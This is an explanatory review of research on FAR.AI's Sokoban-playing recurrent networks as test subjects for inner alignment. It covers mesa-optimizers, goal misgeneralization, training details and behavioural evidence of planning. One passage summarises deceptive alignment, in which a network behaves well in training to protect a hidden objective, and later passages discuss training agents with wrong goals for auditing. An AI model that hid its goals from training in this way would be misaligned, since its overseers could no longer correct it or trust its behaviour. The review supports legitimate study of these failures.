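# Learned planners in Sokoban-playing recurrent networks as test subjects for inner-alignment research

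## Background: Sokoban, learned planners and misaligned goals

Inner alignment is the problem of getting a trained AI system to pursue the goal that its training rewarded, rather than another goal that happened to earn the same reward. For years, researchers discussed it mostly through thought experiments because they had no clear-cut example of a neural network with its own goal. Small networks that play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban have given them something more definite to study. These networks learn by trial and error, without a built-in planner, yet they come to form plans that run dozens of moves ahead. In July 2024, FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation in Berkeley, California, released one of these networks for others to examine.

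### The puzzle

Hiroyuki Imabayashi created Sokoban in 1981; the Japanese name means "warehouse keeper". The player moves around a warehouse one square at a time and has to get every box onto a target square. Walking into a box pushes it one square, unless a wall or another box blocks it. The player cannot pull boxes. On the board below, # is a wall, @ the player, $ a box and the dot a target.

```
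######
#    #
# $  #
#  @ #
#   .#
######
```

The shortest solution takes nine moves. The player goes up, up and left to stand above the box, pushes it down twice, steps left and then down to get behind it, and pushes it right twice. A player who instead goes up once and then left loses the level on the second move, because that pushes the box against the left-hand wall. To push it back to the right, the player would have to stand inside that wall. The box can still move up and down along the wall, but the target is in another column. A box in a corner cannot move at all, and two boxes side by side against a wall block each other from moving.

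The game gives no signal when a push has made the level unsolvable. Moves remain legal, and the player can keep moving until time runs out. Mistakes are harder to spot with several boxes, because a box pushed onto a target can still block the way for the next one. A good player therefore has to work out what a push will do before making it, which is why AI researchers have long used Sokoban to test planning.

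*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) notes that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete. That puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, and no known method solves every level in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the board. This result concerns boards of unlimited size, though. Most work on learned planners uses ten-by-ten levels with a surrounding wall and four boxes. Conventional search programs can find the best solution to many of these levels, which gives researchers something to compare a network's play against.

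### Learning to act from reward

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward after each action. A training procedure adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward in total. For example, FAR.AI's Sokoban agent gains 1 point for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for finishing a level, and loses 0.1 points with every step.

The kind of network that FAR.AI released goes back to a team at DeepMind. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained agents that produce two outputs at every time step. One is the policy, a probability for each available move, given everything the agent has observed so far. The other is the value estimate, a single number that predicts the return, meaning the sum of the rewards still to come:

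Gₜ = Rₜ + γRₜ₊₁ + γ²Rₜ₊₂ + …

Here R is the reward at each step and γ is the discount factor, a number no greater than one. Values below one make later rewards count for less. Training uses the value estimate to improve the policy. If the return after a move exceeds the value estimate, training changes the network's weights to make that move more likely in that situation, and if the return falls short, it makes the move less likely. Researchers call this an actor-critic method, with the policy as actor and the value estimate as critic.

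The fatal push on the small board shows why an agent needs something like a value estimate. The push earns the same small penalty as any other step, but it lowers the best return the agent can still achieve from about ten points to less than zero. A good critic's estimate should drop immediately. The critic is trained to predict reward, however, and after training the policy chooses the moves, so the critic's output is not necessarily the agent's goal. Only examining the network can show whether the policy internally relies on anything like the critic's estimate.

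Agents also differ in how they look ahead. A model-based agent contains an explicit model of its environment, which predicts the results of actions, and runs a planning algorithm on that model. MuZero, another DeepMind system, is the usual example. It tries out branching sequences of moves in a learned model before it picks one. A model-free agent has no such component. It takes in observations and outputs a move, so any lookahead has to happen in the network's weights, in a form that nobody designed.

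"Model-free" thus describes how people built an agent and leaves open what it does internally after training. Guez and colleagues asked whether it would make sense to deny that a network plans if it had learned to imitate a planning program almost perfectly. They judged planning by its outward effects. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) instead examines the agent's internals. Its definition of planning does not require an explicit model, but the agent must form sequences of future actions, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let the result influence what it does.

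In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, the paper behind FAR.AI's release, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) made a finer distinction between a plan and a search. A plan is a sequence of future actions. A search generates several whole or partial plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the best. An agent could have a plan without searching, for instance by producing a single route out of trained habit and correcting it along the way. The best-known definition of a learned optimizer depends on this distinction.

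### Optimizers that come out of training

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through a space of options (outputs, plans, policies) for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within the system. Because both the search and the objective must be internal, good results alone can't establish that a system is an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but it does no searching itself; the person who designed it did. An ordinary image classifier likewise produces good results without searching internally.

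Training a neural network is a search for weights that do well on some measure. Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimizer and its measure the base objective, or training objective. In reinforcement learning, this objective is the expected return. The trained network may also run a search of its own, in which case it is a mesa-optimizer (from a Greek word for "below", the counterpart of "meta"), and the criterion it uses to choose among options is its mesa-objective, or learned objective. Programmers specify only the training objective, and the learned objective is whatever criterion training found that produced good results on the training examples.

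"Risks from Learned Optimization" adds a third notion, the behavioral objective, which is the goal an ideal observer would infer from the system's behavior. Every object has one in a trivial sense, since a bottle cap perfectly achieves the goal of behaving like a bottle cap. A real mesa-optimizer's behavioral objective should largely reflect its learned objective, but the reliability of inferring one from the other depends on the range of situations in which someone has observed the system.

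Outer alignment means getting the training objective to match what the designers want. Inner alignment means getting the learned objective to match the training objective. Sokoban is a fairly good setting for studying inner alignment separately, because the inner problem remains but there is almost no outer alignment problem. The designers want solved levels and the reward is for solving levels, although the penalty per step can make it worthwhile to play faster and fail some levels.

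Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the inner alignment problem with an agent that learns to find the door in a maze, where every door in training is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" therefore earn the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, an agent that learned to reach doors walks to the door, while one that learned to reach red things walks just as skilfully to a red object. They call the second agent pseudo-aligned. An agent whose objective keeps agreeing with the training objective in new situations is robustly aligned. Testing in more red-door mazes cannot distinguish the two agents, so researchers have to change the maze or look inside the agent.

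Why would training produce a searcher in the first place, when it could produce a stock of good habits? The paper offers a small model. Suppose an environment contains N different situations, each of which calls for its own policy, and measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the set of options left. Training has P bits to spend. Building a network that can perform x bits of search for itself costs f(x) of them, and training spreads the rest over the N situations as ready-made habits. Each situation then receives

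(P − f(x))/N + x

bits in total. The habits get thinner as N grows, whereas the search applies in full to whatever situation comes up. Provided that search becomes steadily more expensive to build, the total peaks where one more bit of it would cost training N bits, that is, where f′(x) = N. The more varied the environment, the more search it pays to learn.

Sokoban fits this picture fairly well. FAR.AI trained its agent on 900,000 levels, and a sequence of moves memorized for one is useless on another. But the levels have a lot in common (corners are always bad), so the assumption that every situation needs its own policy is too strong, and Hubinger and colleagues themselves call the model a toy. Another factor they name applies more directly. A network that can store intermediate results has more time to complete a long computation, so recurrent networks like the Sokoban agents, which pass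 information from one time step to the next, seem more likely to become mesa-optimizers.

In 2019 the same researchers expected mesa-optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time, so a small Sokoban-playing network was not the obvious place to look for it. They also conceded that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, which would make it hard to tell whether any given network is one. Part of the disagreement over what the Sokoban network is comes from this lack of a definition.

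Much of the worry about mesa-optimizers concerns deceptive alignment, in which a network behaves well during training to protect an objective of its own. Hubinger and colleagues argue that this requires an objective that extends beyond the next weight update, some model of the training process, and an expectation that the threat of modification will pass. A Sokoban agent that observes only a ten-by-ten picture is very unlikely to meet these conditions. If it had the wrong goal, it would presumably pursue that goal openly on any board where the wrong and right goals called for different moves.

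This broader kind of failure is called goal misgeneralization, and its definition does not depend on any theory of what happens inside the agent. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a failure in which an agent in a new environment still acts capably but earns little reward because it appears to optimize something else. One agent in the paper learned to run to the right-hand end of a level, where the coin had always been during training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds that the agent must also be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting, and states that it need not represent any goal internally. An agent that is only a bundle of habits can therefore show goal misgeneralization without having a misaligned learned objective in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, because it has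 no such objective. Behavioural tests may be enough to establish goal misgeneralization, but a claim about a learned objective needs evidence from inside the network.

A model organism, a term borrowed from biology, is a model that researchers build or choose because it has a known property, so that they can study that property and test ways of detecting it. An audit is an attempt to establish which objective a model pursues. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses "alignment auditing" more broadly, to mean the search for any hidden or unintended behaviour. It provides 56 language models with implanted behaviours, so that researchers can check whether an auditor's answer is right.

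### What FAR.AI proposed

Guez and colleagues had published their results and puzzle levels in 2019, but outsiders did not have the trained network. FAR.AI trained its own version and announced it on 23 July 2024 in *Pacing Outside the Box*. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) released the agents and the code, wrote that the details of the internal planning process "remain mysterious", and invited other interpretability researchers (people who study the inner workings of neural networks) to work on them. They described the release as a first step in a longer programme to detect mesa-optimizers automatically, understand their goals, and modify either the goals or the planning procedure so that the system does what people intended.

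FAR.AI presented the network as a model organism for inner-alignment research, but the phrase could mislead, because nobody had put a wrong goal into the network. It learned from the ordinary Sokoban reward, and it was worth releasing because it planned, or at least behaved very much as if it did. One early reader questioned whether the network used extra thinking time to search, since it might instead use the time to extract more complicated features from the current board, as a deeper network without memory would.

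The programme's aims had become more specific by 2026. In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, their slides for that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues said their research objective was to tell reliably whether a neural network is an optimizer and what its true goal is. They also called the Sokoban agent a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer. This was a stronger claim than the 2024 paper had made, since that paper reported, with low confidence, that the agent performs no explicit search.

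The agent's small size is a large part of its appeal. GPT-2 small, a language model that interpretability researchers often study, is tiny by present standards but still has 124 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The Sokoban agent has about 1.3 million. At this size, a few people can inspect the network's internal channels one at a time, and they can hope to explain a behaviour from the weights instead of from a handful of examples.

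The game helps at least as much, because its rules are exact and deterministic and the agent sees the whole board. A researcher who reads a plan out of the network can check square by square whether the plan is legal, whether it solves the level and whether the agent carries it out. The researcher can also move one wall and run the level again. It is much less clear what would count as a correct reading of a language model's plan for a conversation.

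The Sokoban reward is a few lines of code that anyone can read. This helps with most questions about goals, because it gives researchers a fixed standard against which to compare any objective they find inside the network. But the reward does not show which objective the network learned. The red-door agent also had a well-specified reward, and a researcher who looked for "reach a door" in its weights and accepted weak evidence might well have concluded that it was there. To test whether a method finds a network's actual objective rather than the expected one, someone would have to try it on a network whose objective differs from the obvious one, without telling the researcher using the method what that objective is.

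The Sokoban work therefore raises two questions. The first is whether the agent has an objective of its own, in a form that researchers can find. The second is whether someone could train such an agent to have a wrong objective, and whether an auditor who did not know that objective could find it.

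## Choosing and training the agent

Studying either question requires a trained agent, and most researchers in this area have used the same design, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. FAR.AI's main agent is a DRC(3,3). The first number is how many layers the network's core has, and the second is how many ticks it performs, where a tick is one run through all those layers before a move.

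### From the board to a move

The agent receives the board as a ten-by-ten picture, with one pixel per square and different colours for walls, boxes, targets and the player. An encoder with two convolutional layers turns the picture into 32 numbers per square. A convolution computes each square's new values from a small patch of squares around it, using the same weights everywhere on the board. Each of the 32 numbers belongs to a different channel, so each channel is a ten-by-ten grid that a researcher can lay over the board.

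The core consists of ConvLSTM layers. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) carries a memory, the cell state, from one moment to the next, and gates control what enters and leaves it. A ConvLSTM keeps a separate memory for every square and computes its gates by convolution, here over three-by-three patches of squares.

At each tick, a layer receives the encoded board, the output of the layer below and its own output from the previous tick. It also receives a channel that marks the edge of the board with ones, and a summary of the whole board. To make this summary, the network takes the average and maximum of each channel of the layer's previous output, combines them with learned weights and copies the result to every square. Guez and colleagues call this pool-and-inject. It lets information spread across the board immediately, although the summary does not record where anything is.

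Write c(d, n) for the cell state of layer d after tick n, h(d, n) for the layer's output, or hidden state, and u for all the inputs stacked together. The equations that Taufeeque and colleagues give for FAR.AI's network then become:

```
i = tanh(Wi ∗ u + bi)
j = σ(Wj ∗ u + bj)
f = σ(Wf ∗ u + bf)
o = tanh(Wo ∗ u + bo)

c(d, n) = f ⊙ c(d, n−1) + i ⊙ j
h(d, n) = o ⊙ tanh(c(d, n))
```

The W's are convolution weights and the b's are constants, both learned separately for each layer. The star stands for convolution, and ⊙ for multiplying two grids square by square and channel by channel. The function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and tanh to between −1 and 1. Here i is the candidate new content, j controls how much of it is written to memory, f controls how much of the old memory is kept, and o controls how much of the result is passed on. For example, if one channel at one square has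 an old memory of 0.8, with f = 0.5, i = 0.6 and j = 0.9, the new memory is 0.4 + 0.54 = 0.94. With o = −0.5, the output is −0.5 × tanh(0.94), or about −0.37.

That negative sign is possible because FAR.AI used tanh for o, whereas Guez and colleagues, like most people, use σ. The two groups also assign letters differently, so it is easy to misread one paper after reading the other. In the 2019 equations, i is the gate that controls writing, while in FAR.AI's it is the content being written.

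The network runs its three layers three times, or ticks, per move, and a feedback connection forces these nine computations to happen in sequence. Layer 1 has no layer below it, so it receives layer 3's output from the previous tick and cannot begin its second tick until layer 3 has finished its first. Without the feedback, each layer would depend only on the layer below and its own earlier output, and the longest chain within one move would be five computations. Each computation in the chain can carry information one square further, so nine are enough to cross the eight-by-eight playable area in a straight line, but not to follow a long, winding corridor.

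When Guez and colleagues removed the feedback connection, their agents varied more from run to run, but their final performance was only slightly worse. One likely reason is that cell states and hidden states carry over to the next time step, so the network can continue a computation it began a move earlier.

After the third tick, the network flattens the last layer's 3,200 numbers (ten by ten squares, 32 channels) and feeds them to a dense layer of 256 units. From these units' outputs, one output head computes the policy and another computes the value estimate.

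Nearly two thirds of DRC(3,3)'s 1,285,125 parameters are in this final stage, in the weights between the 3,200 numbers and the 256 units. These weights also tie the agent to ten-by-ten boards. DRC(1,1) has two fewer layers and 987,525 parameters, so each ConvLSTM layer has 148,800, and the three layers in DRC(3,3) make up about a third of the network. The repeated ticks add no parameters because every tick uses the same weights.

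The trained network uses rather little of the memory its equations allow. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the cell state with its average value at the first tick of every move, the solve rate fell by about 21%. Doing the same to the forget gate f reduced the solve rate by under 3%, but doing it to i, j, o or the hidden state left the agent unable to solve any level. Most of the information carried from move to move thus travels through the hidden state, which makes the network easier to interpret because there is only one main place to look.

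### Rewards and training

FAR.AI's agent earns points for placing boxes on targets and for finishing the level. It loses 0.1 points per step and 1 point each time it pushes a box off a target. The median solution to the training levels takes 30 steps. Solving a level in 30 steps without pushing a box off its target earns 4 points for the boxes and 10 for finishing, minus 3 for the steps, for a total of 11.

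The step penalty differs between studies. FAR.AI used 0.1, while Guez and colleagues give it as 0.01 in their appendix, and Bush and colleagues also used 0.01. This tenfold difference matters less because the discount factor also penalizes delay. All three groups used γ = 0.97, so a finishing bonus 30 steps away is worth only about 4 points, and one wasted step reduces that by 3%, or 0.12 points. Counting only this bonus and the step penalty, a wasted step lowers the return by 0.22 points under FAR.AI's rewards and 0.13 under the others. Both schemes reward speed, so a researcher who expects to find only "solve the level" inside the network has left out part of the training objective.

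Taufeeque and colleagues trained the agent with IMPALA, an actor-critic method in which many copies of the agent play while a learner updates the weights. In each round, 256 copies played 20 steps each, and the learner made one update from these 5,120 steps. The copies always played with the previous round's weights, so a correction called V-trace adjusts for the difference between that older policy and the newer one. Most solutions take more than 20 steps. Rewards beyond the end of a 20-step segment reach the policy only through the critic's estimate of them, so a poor critic would make long plans hard to learn.

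FAR.AI trained the agent for 2,002,944,000 steps, or 391,200 updates. It had aimed for two billion steps and attributed the surplus to a rounding error. Each episode had a random time limit between 91 and 120 steps, so that episodes running in parallel would not all end together. FAR.AI found that normalizing the advantages (the gaps between actual returns and the critic's estimates) does considerable harm in this setup. In its preliminary experiments, agents trained with PPO, the more common algorithm, solved substantially fewer levels.

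### The levels

The levels come from Boxoban, a collection that DeepMind generated with a program and released with the 2019 paper. Its main part, the unfiltered set, has 900,000 levels for training, which FAR.AI used to train its agent, and another 100,000 for testing.

To make the medium set, Guez and colleagues trained a DRC(1,1) whose memory they wiped at every time step. It solved about 95% of the unfiltered levels. They then generated new levels and kept those it failed to solve in ten attempts, using 450,000 for training and 50,000 for testing. For the hard set, they trained a DRC(3,3) on a mixture of easy and medium levels until it solved around 85%. They then took a separate batch of medium levels and kept the first 3,332 that this agent failed to solve in ten attempts.

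"Hard" therefore means hard for a certain kind of network. A level with a long but obvious solution may count as easy, and the hard set is probably a little unfair to DRC(3,3) agents, since it consists of levels that one of them failed to solve. The unfiltered set still contains difficult levels, so the sets differ less cleanly than their names suggest.

The size of the training set matters a good deal. When Guez and colleagues trained on only 10,000 levels, DRC(3,3) did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on its training levels, and DRC(1,1) did 33.5 points worse. Agents trained on only 1,000 levels did not master even those. Guez and colleagues suspect that a large collection contains enough easy levels for an agent to start learning.

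### How well different networks play

In the 2019 comparison, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of unfiltered test levels after a billion steps. A ResNet, a deep convolutional network without memory, solved 96%, and a plainer convolutional network solved 92%. I2A, an agent with a built-in model for predicting the results of its moves, reached 84%. An LSTM of the same depth but without the grid structure reached 74%. The differences were much larger after 20 million steps, when DRC(3,3) solved 80% and none of the others solved more than 25%.

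The comparison shows that memory alone was not enough, because the flat LSTM did worse than a convolutional network even though only the LSTM had memory and ticks. The figures do not show that built-in planning is a handicap. I2A's designers had originally reported 90%, with a model trained in advance and an endless supply of new levels, and Guez and colleagues tuned their DRC settings on Sokoban itself.

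FAR.AI's replication gives a better idea of what two billion steps buy. These are the percentages of levels solved by the runs that Taufeeque and colleagues chose for their main analysis:

| Training steps | DRC(3,3), unfiltered | ResNet, unfiltered | DRC(3,3), medium | ResNet, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 95.4 | 87.8 | 47.9 | 18.6 |
| 500 million | 97.9 | 93.1 | 66.6 | 39.7 |
| 1 billion | 99.2 | 95.4 | 70.4 | 50.0 |
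| 2 billion | 99.3 | 97.9 | 76.6 | 59.4 |

DRC(3,3) barely improved on unfiltered levels over the second billion training steps, and the ResNet nearly caught up. Both agents were still improving on medium levels, where the gap between them stayed wide. Unfiltered levels are therefore a poor test for telling these agents apart. Training on medium levels seems to produce a stronger player, since Guez and colleagues reached 91.5% on medium levels that way after a billion steps, though with a somewhat different set-up.

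### What to start from now

FAR.AI's official weights are in *learned-planner* (FAR AI, 2024), a repository on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The checkpoints (saved copies of a network's weights) were uploaded on 15 July 2024, and their Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use and modify them. The repository has folders for DRC(3,3), DRC(1,1) and the ResNet, and the DRC(3,3) folder holds five separate training runs. In *Trained learned planners*, Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024) name the best checkpoint of each type; for DRC(3,3), it comes from the run labelled "bkynosqi". Each checkpoint comes with a settings file.

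The same repository contains trained probes, which are simple models that read facts from a network's activations. It also contains sparse autoencoders, which are meant to split activations into more readable parts. The code for loading the networks and the code for training them are in two other repositories. FAR.AI also published shortest solutions for Boxoban levels, so others can skip a search that can take up to 15 minutes per level. Some of FAR.AI's probes are Python pickle files, which can run code when someone opens them.

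There is little reason to train a new planner just to study how one works. Most later findings describe the released DRC(3,3) network, and training another takes considerable work. Taufeeque and colleagues found the 2019 results hard to reproduce, and an earlier attempt by another group had learned more slowly and peaked lower. But anyone who wants an agent with a different goal has to train it with a new reward, either from scratch or starting from a released checkpoint.

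The three released designs suit different purposes. DRC(1,1) has a single layer and a single tick, which makes it attractive to analyze, but it plays worse, and FAR.AI's training runs for it were unstable and did not match the 2019 curve. The ResNet has no memory between moves and cannot use extra thinking time, so it is mainly useful as a comparison. DRC(3,3) is the sensible default, mostly because so much is known about it.

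DRC(3,3) may not be the best design, though. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) trained ConvLSTM agents that make a single pass per move, and varied the number of layers while keeping the amount of computation about the same. Agents with memory between moves did best with two to four layers. Those without it needed more, and at the largest amount of computation their performance was still rising as layers were added, up to the sixteen tested. A shallow network that makes one pass per move would be simpler to trace, but anyone who chose one would have to redo the groundwork that already exists for DRC(3,3).

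Input format is another choice. FAR.AI's agent receives colours, from which its encoder must infer what is on each square. Bush and colleagues gave their DRC(3,3) a symbolic 8×8 board, without the outer wall, in which seven entries per square indicate a wall, a box on a target, empty floor and so on. They trained it for 250 million steps, an eighth of FAR.AI's total, and it solved 97.3% of unseen unfiltered levels. Their agent can also stand still, which FAR.AI's cannot.

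Symbolic input is cleaner and probably the better choice for a new project, but colour input is still manageable. FAR.AI's encoder applies no nonlinear function, so Taufeeque and colleagues could multiply its weights by those of a gate to see which colours on which squares drive that gate. Many channels in their network are offset by a square or two from the part of the board they describe, which is more of a nuisance because a researcher has to shift them back before interpreting them.

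The last choice is how many training runs to do. Each run starts from a random seed, a number that fixes the initial weights, and two seeds can produce different networks from the same reward and levels. One network is enough to show that training can produce a planner, but it takes several to show what training usually produces. The released agents help with this, because Taufeeque and colleagues worked out the mechanism in one DRC(3,3) and could then look for it in four others. Several seeds matter even more when the agent is meant to learn a wrong goal, because if two goals earn equal reward during training, one run may produce an agent with the first goal and another run an agent with the second.

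## Testing from behaviour whether the agent plans

An agent that solves 99% of new Sokoban levels may be planning, or it may have learned a very good set of habits. Guez and colleagues tried to tell which without examining the network's internals. They called their approach behaviourist and looked for three abilities they would expect of any planner: handling unfamiliar situations, learning from fairly little data, and performing better with more computation time.

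### New levels and small training sets

There are too many possible Sokoban boards for a network to memorize a good move for each, but a planner can work out the consequences of its moves on whatever board it faces. To test for this ability, Guez and colleagues trained agents on levels with four boxes and then gave them levels of the same size with up to seven. With seven boxes, the success rate of DRC(3,3) fell by only 3.5% and stayed above 90%, while that of the smaller DRC(1,1) fell by 18.5%, to below 80%. I2A, the agent with a built-in model, had lost 34% in the same set-up when its designers tested it.

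The second test is based on the idea that the rules of a game are easier to learn than the right move in every position. An agent that has learned something like the rules and plans with them should need fewer training levels. DRC(3,3) again did much better than DRC(1,1). After training on only 10,000 levels, its performance dropped about a fifth as much on new levels.

These results rule out crude memorization, but they are weaker evidence of planning than they appear to be. DRC(3,3) has more layers than DRC(1,1) and does about three times as much computation, so the comparison doesn't isolate planning. Guez and colleagues also trained both networks to copy an expert's moves, without any reward. On small datasets the two made similar numbers of errors in training, but DRC(3,3) again did better on new levels. Some of its advantage may therefore come from the architecture, regardless of what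 the network learns to do with it.

FAR.AI's replication also makes the behavioural evidence harder to interpret. If DRC(3,3) planned and the ResNet relied mostly on habit, DRC(3,3)'s lead should grow on levels that need more foresight. It solves 42.8% of the hard levels and the ResNet solves 26.2%, but it is also better at the easy ones. In *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024) compared copies of both networks saved at different points in training. Copies that were equally good on unfiltered levels were also about equally good on harder ones. For instance, the ResNet after a billion steps and DRC(3,3) after 100 million did equally well on the unfiltered set and were only about two points apart on the medium one. The match isn't exact, since at 97.9% on unfiltered levels DRC(3,3) was about seven points ahead on medium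 ones. In any case, success rates are weak evidence of how a network chooses its moves, and the ResNet might plan too, within a single pass.

### More time to think

The third test is more direct because it changes only the amount of computation. Guez and colleagues held their trained agents still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. On each of these thinking steps, the network saw the same board and updated its memory, but its chosen move had no effect. They tested five networks on the same 5,000 medium levels, and the extra steps raised the success rate by about 5%. A flat LSTM, which has memory but no grid structure, did not benefit from the extra steps.

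Garriga-Alonso and colleagues repeated the experiment on all 50,000 medium validation levels. Their DRC(3,3) solved 76.6% of them without thinking steps and 81.3% with six, a gain of 4.7 percentage points. More steps than that brought no further improvement, and the success rate levelled off or fell slightly. The overall gain also hides some losses:

| Effect of six thinking steps | Share of levels (%) |
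|---|---|
| Newly solved | 6.87 |
| No longer solved | 2.23 |
| Solved either way, higher return | 18.98 |
| Solved either way, same return | 50.16 |
| Solved either way, lower return | 5.26 |
| Failed either way, same or higher return | 15.14 |
| Failed either way, lower return | 1.36 |

With six steps, the agent solved almost 30% of the levels it otherwise failed, but failed about 3% of those it otherwise solved. On most levels, the steps did not change the return.

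In one of the rescued levels, the agent without thinking time pushes a nearby box one square to the right and then goes back for another box. By then, a third box can no longer reach its target. After six thinking steps, the agent starts with the other box and solves the level. In another level, thinking time makes the agent slower because it begins at the far end and then has to walk back.

Greedy early pushes seem to be a common cause of failure. In the levels that the agent solved only with thinking time, it took longer to get the first three boxes onto targets with thinking time than without it. But across all levels, thinking time made it place every box sooner. The average time for the fourth box in the levels solved only with thinking time is harder to interpret, because it leaves out boxes that never reached a target, and the agent never finished those levels without thinking time.

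Garriga-Alonso and colleagues note that this impatience may be a sensible response to the reward, and rough arithmetic supports them. By the end of training, the agent fails only about 0.7% of unfiltered levels, the kind it trained on. Turning a failure into a success is worth roughly 20 points: 10 for finishing, about one for the last box, and perhaps nine in step penalties avoided by finishing before time runs out. If six extra steps on every level rescued every failure, the average gain would be about 0.14 points per level, but the extra steps would lose 0.6 points, at 0.1 each. The agent therefore scores higher by acting promptly and taking extra time only on the levels that need it.

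Garriga-Alonso and colleagues measured the benefit of thinking time throughout training as the difference between the success rates with eight thinking steps and with none. The benefit was already strong by 70 million steps, less than 4% of the way through training. It then kept growing on hard levels but slowly shrank on medium ones. Bush and colleagues saw a similar early rise in their own DRC(3,3), at about the time they could first use probes to decode a plan from the network's activations.

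Garriga-Alonso and colleagues suggest that extra thinking time helps less on medium levels later in training because the agent's habits improve, so fewer levels need much thought, and because the agent gets better at taking extra time by itself when it needs it. The benefit probably also shrank because there were far fewer failures left for thinking time to fix. The agent failed 52% of medium levels after 100 million steps but only 23% at the end of training. The smaller benefit therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the network relies less on whatever it does with the extra time.

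Extra thinking time helps the agent only up to a point. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues also tested it on collections of puzzles from outside Boxoban, with boards of various sizes. For larger boards, they used probes to read the next move from the hidden state, because the network's last layers only fit ten-by-ten boards. On most collections, two to four thinking steps helped a little, and adding more did not help. Some levels were exceptions. The agent needed 128 thinking steps to solve one, and it solved another with up to 16 steps but failed it with 32 or more.

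A conventional search program benefits much more from long running times than a DRC network does. Guez and colleagues combined a tree search with a DRC(1,1) that suggested promising moves, and the combination solved 94% of the hard levels in ten hours. Their best network on those levels, a DRC(9,1) trained on medium levels, solved 80% on its own in under 48 minutes.

### Pacing

FAR.AI's agent sometimes takes extra steps to gain time to think. In one level it walks down, up, down again and back before it touches a box, although it loses 0.1 points with every step, and then solves the level without a mistake. When given six thinking steps first, it goes straight to the first box and plays the same solution. This explains some of the higher returns in the table, since an agent that has already had time to think doesn't lose points on those extra steps.

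To find out how common such pacing is, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues looked for cycles, stretches of play that bring the whole game back to an earlier state. After leaving out redundant cycles, they found 13,702 on the medium levels, or about one for every four levels. Most began within the first five steps, when the network has had the least time to work on the level.

Six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of these early cycles. The thinking steps don't change the board, so an agent that reacted only to the current board would have cycled anyway. This agent's cycling must therefore depend partly on what is in its memory. In the smaller network, DRC(1,1), thinking steps removed about 60% of the early cycles, which Garriga-Alonso and colleagues take as a sign that more of its cycles are accidental.

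They then tested cycles anywhere in a level. Wherever the agent had walked a cycle of N steps, they gave it N thinking steps instead. In 82.39% of cases the agent started no new cycle during the next N steps. On at least 60% of levels it then took the same actions as it had after the original cycle for at least 30 steps. A typical solution is about 30 steps long.

The experiment shows that standing still can usually replace walking in a circle, so the walk seems to matter mainly for the computation that happens during it. In FAR.AI's announcement, Taufeeque and colleagues wrote that this confirms that the network uses the cycles to formulate a plan. The experiment doesn't quite establish that, because it doesn't show what the network computes.

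Some cycles may also be plain indecision. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues built a level with two equally good routes to a single box. The agent took three steps to the right, then turned round and went left. Giving it time to settle on a route would presumably remove this kind of cycle too. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues also describe the pacing as deliberate, which is probably too strong a word for a habit that reward may simply have reinforced. A probe trained to detect whether the agent was in a cycle did poorly, and they concluded that the network probably doesn't represent whether it is in one.

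Garriga-Alonso and colleagues speculate that the reward explains the agent's pacing. Training should reinforce pacing where the extra computation raises the return by more than the added steps reduce it, and discourage pacing on easy levels.

*When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) extends the standard mathematical model of a reinforcement learning task to cover an agent that can act on its own internal state. In this model, thinking emerges as a strategy for improving the agent's eventual choice of action in the outside world. Pacing is a clumsy version of this, because the Sokoban agent has no separate action for thinking and has to make a harmless move while its memory updates.

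### What the network might be doing with the time

An early reader of FAR.AI's announcement objected that the network might spend the extra time extracting features from the current board and never look ahead. None of these experiments can fully answer that objection. Six thinking steps run the three ConvLSTM layers another 18 times, which adds 54 layers' worth of computation, and it would be surprising if that much computation made no difference, even without lookahead.

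Suppose a network computed a danger map, marking every square from which a box can no longer reach any target. It could start with the corners and spread the marks outwards a little at every tick. An agent with this map would avoid many fatal pushes, and it would play better if the map had time to fill in before the first move. It might even learn to pace back and forth to gain that time. But the agent wouldn't represent any sequence of future actions, so it wouldn't have a plan.

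Garriga-Alonso and colleagues used A*, a standard search program, to find the shortest solution to each level. Levels on which the agent needed more thinking steps tended to have longer solutions. This fits the idea that the agent was working out a longer plan, but it is limited evidence, because almost any computation about distant squares needs more time. Apart from the rough summary of the whole board, each layer passes information only to neighbouring squares.

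A* also provides a measure of how much searching a level requires. It keeps a list of positions it has reached and repeatedly expands the most promising one by generating the positions that can follow it. If the network searched in a similar way, it should need more thinking steps on levels where A* expands more positions. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues found only a weak and noisy relationship.

That is evidence against a close resemblance to A*, but only weak evidence against search in general. A* estimated how promising a position was by adding up the distances from each box to its nearest target, ignoring walls. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues suspect that the network relies on different rules of thumb. If the network could recognize hopeless positions immediately, it could skip most of the positions that A* has to expand, so a level that takes A* a lot of work could be easy for the network.

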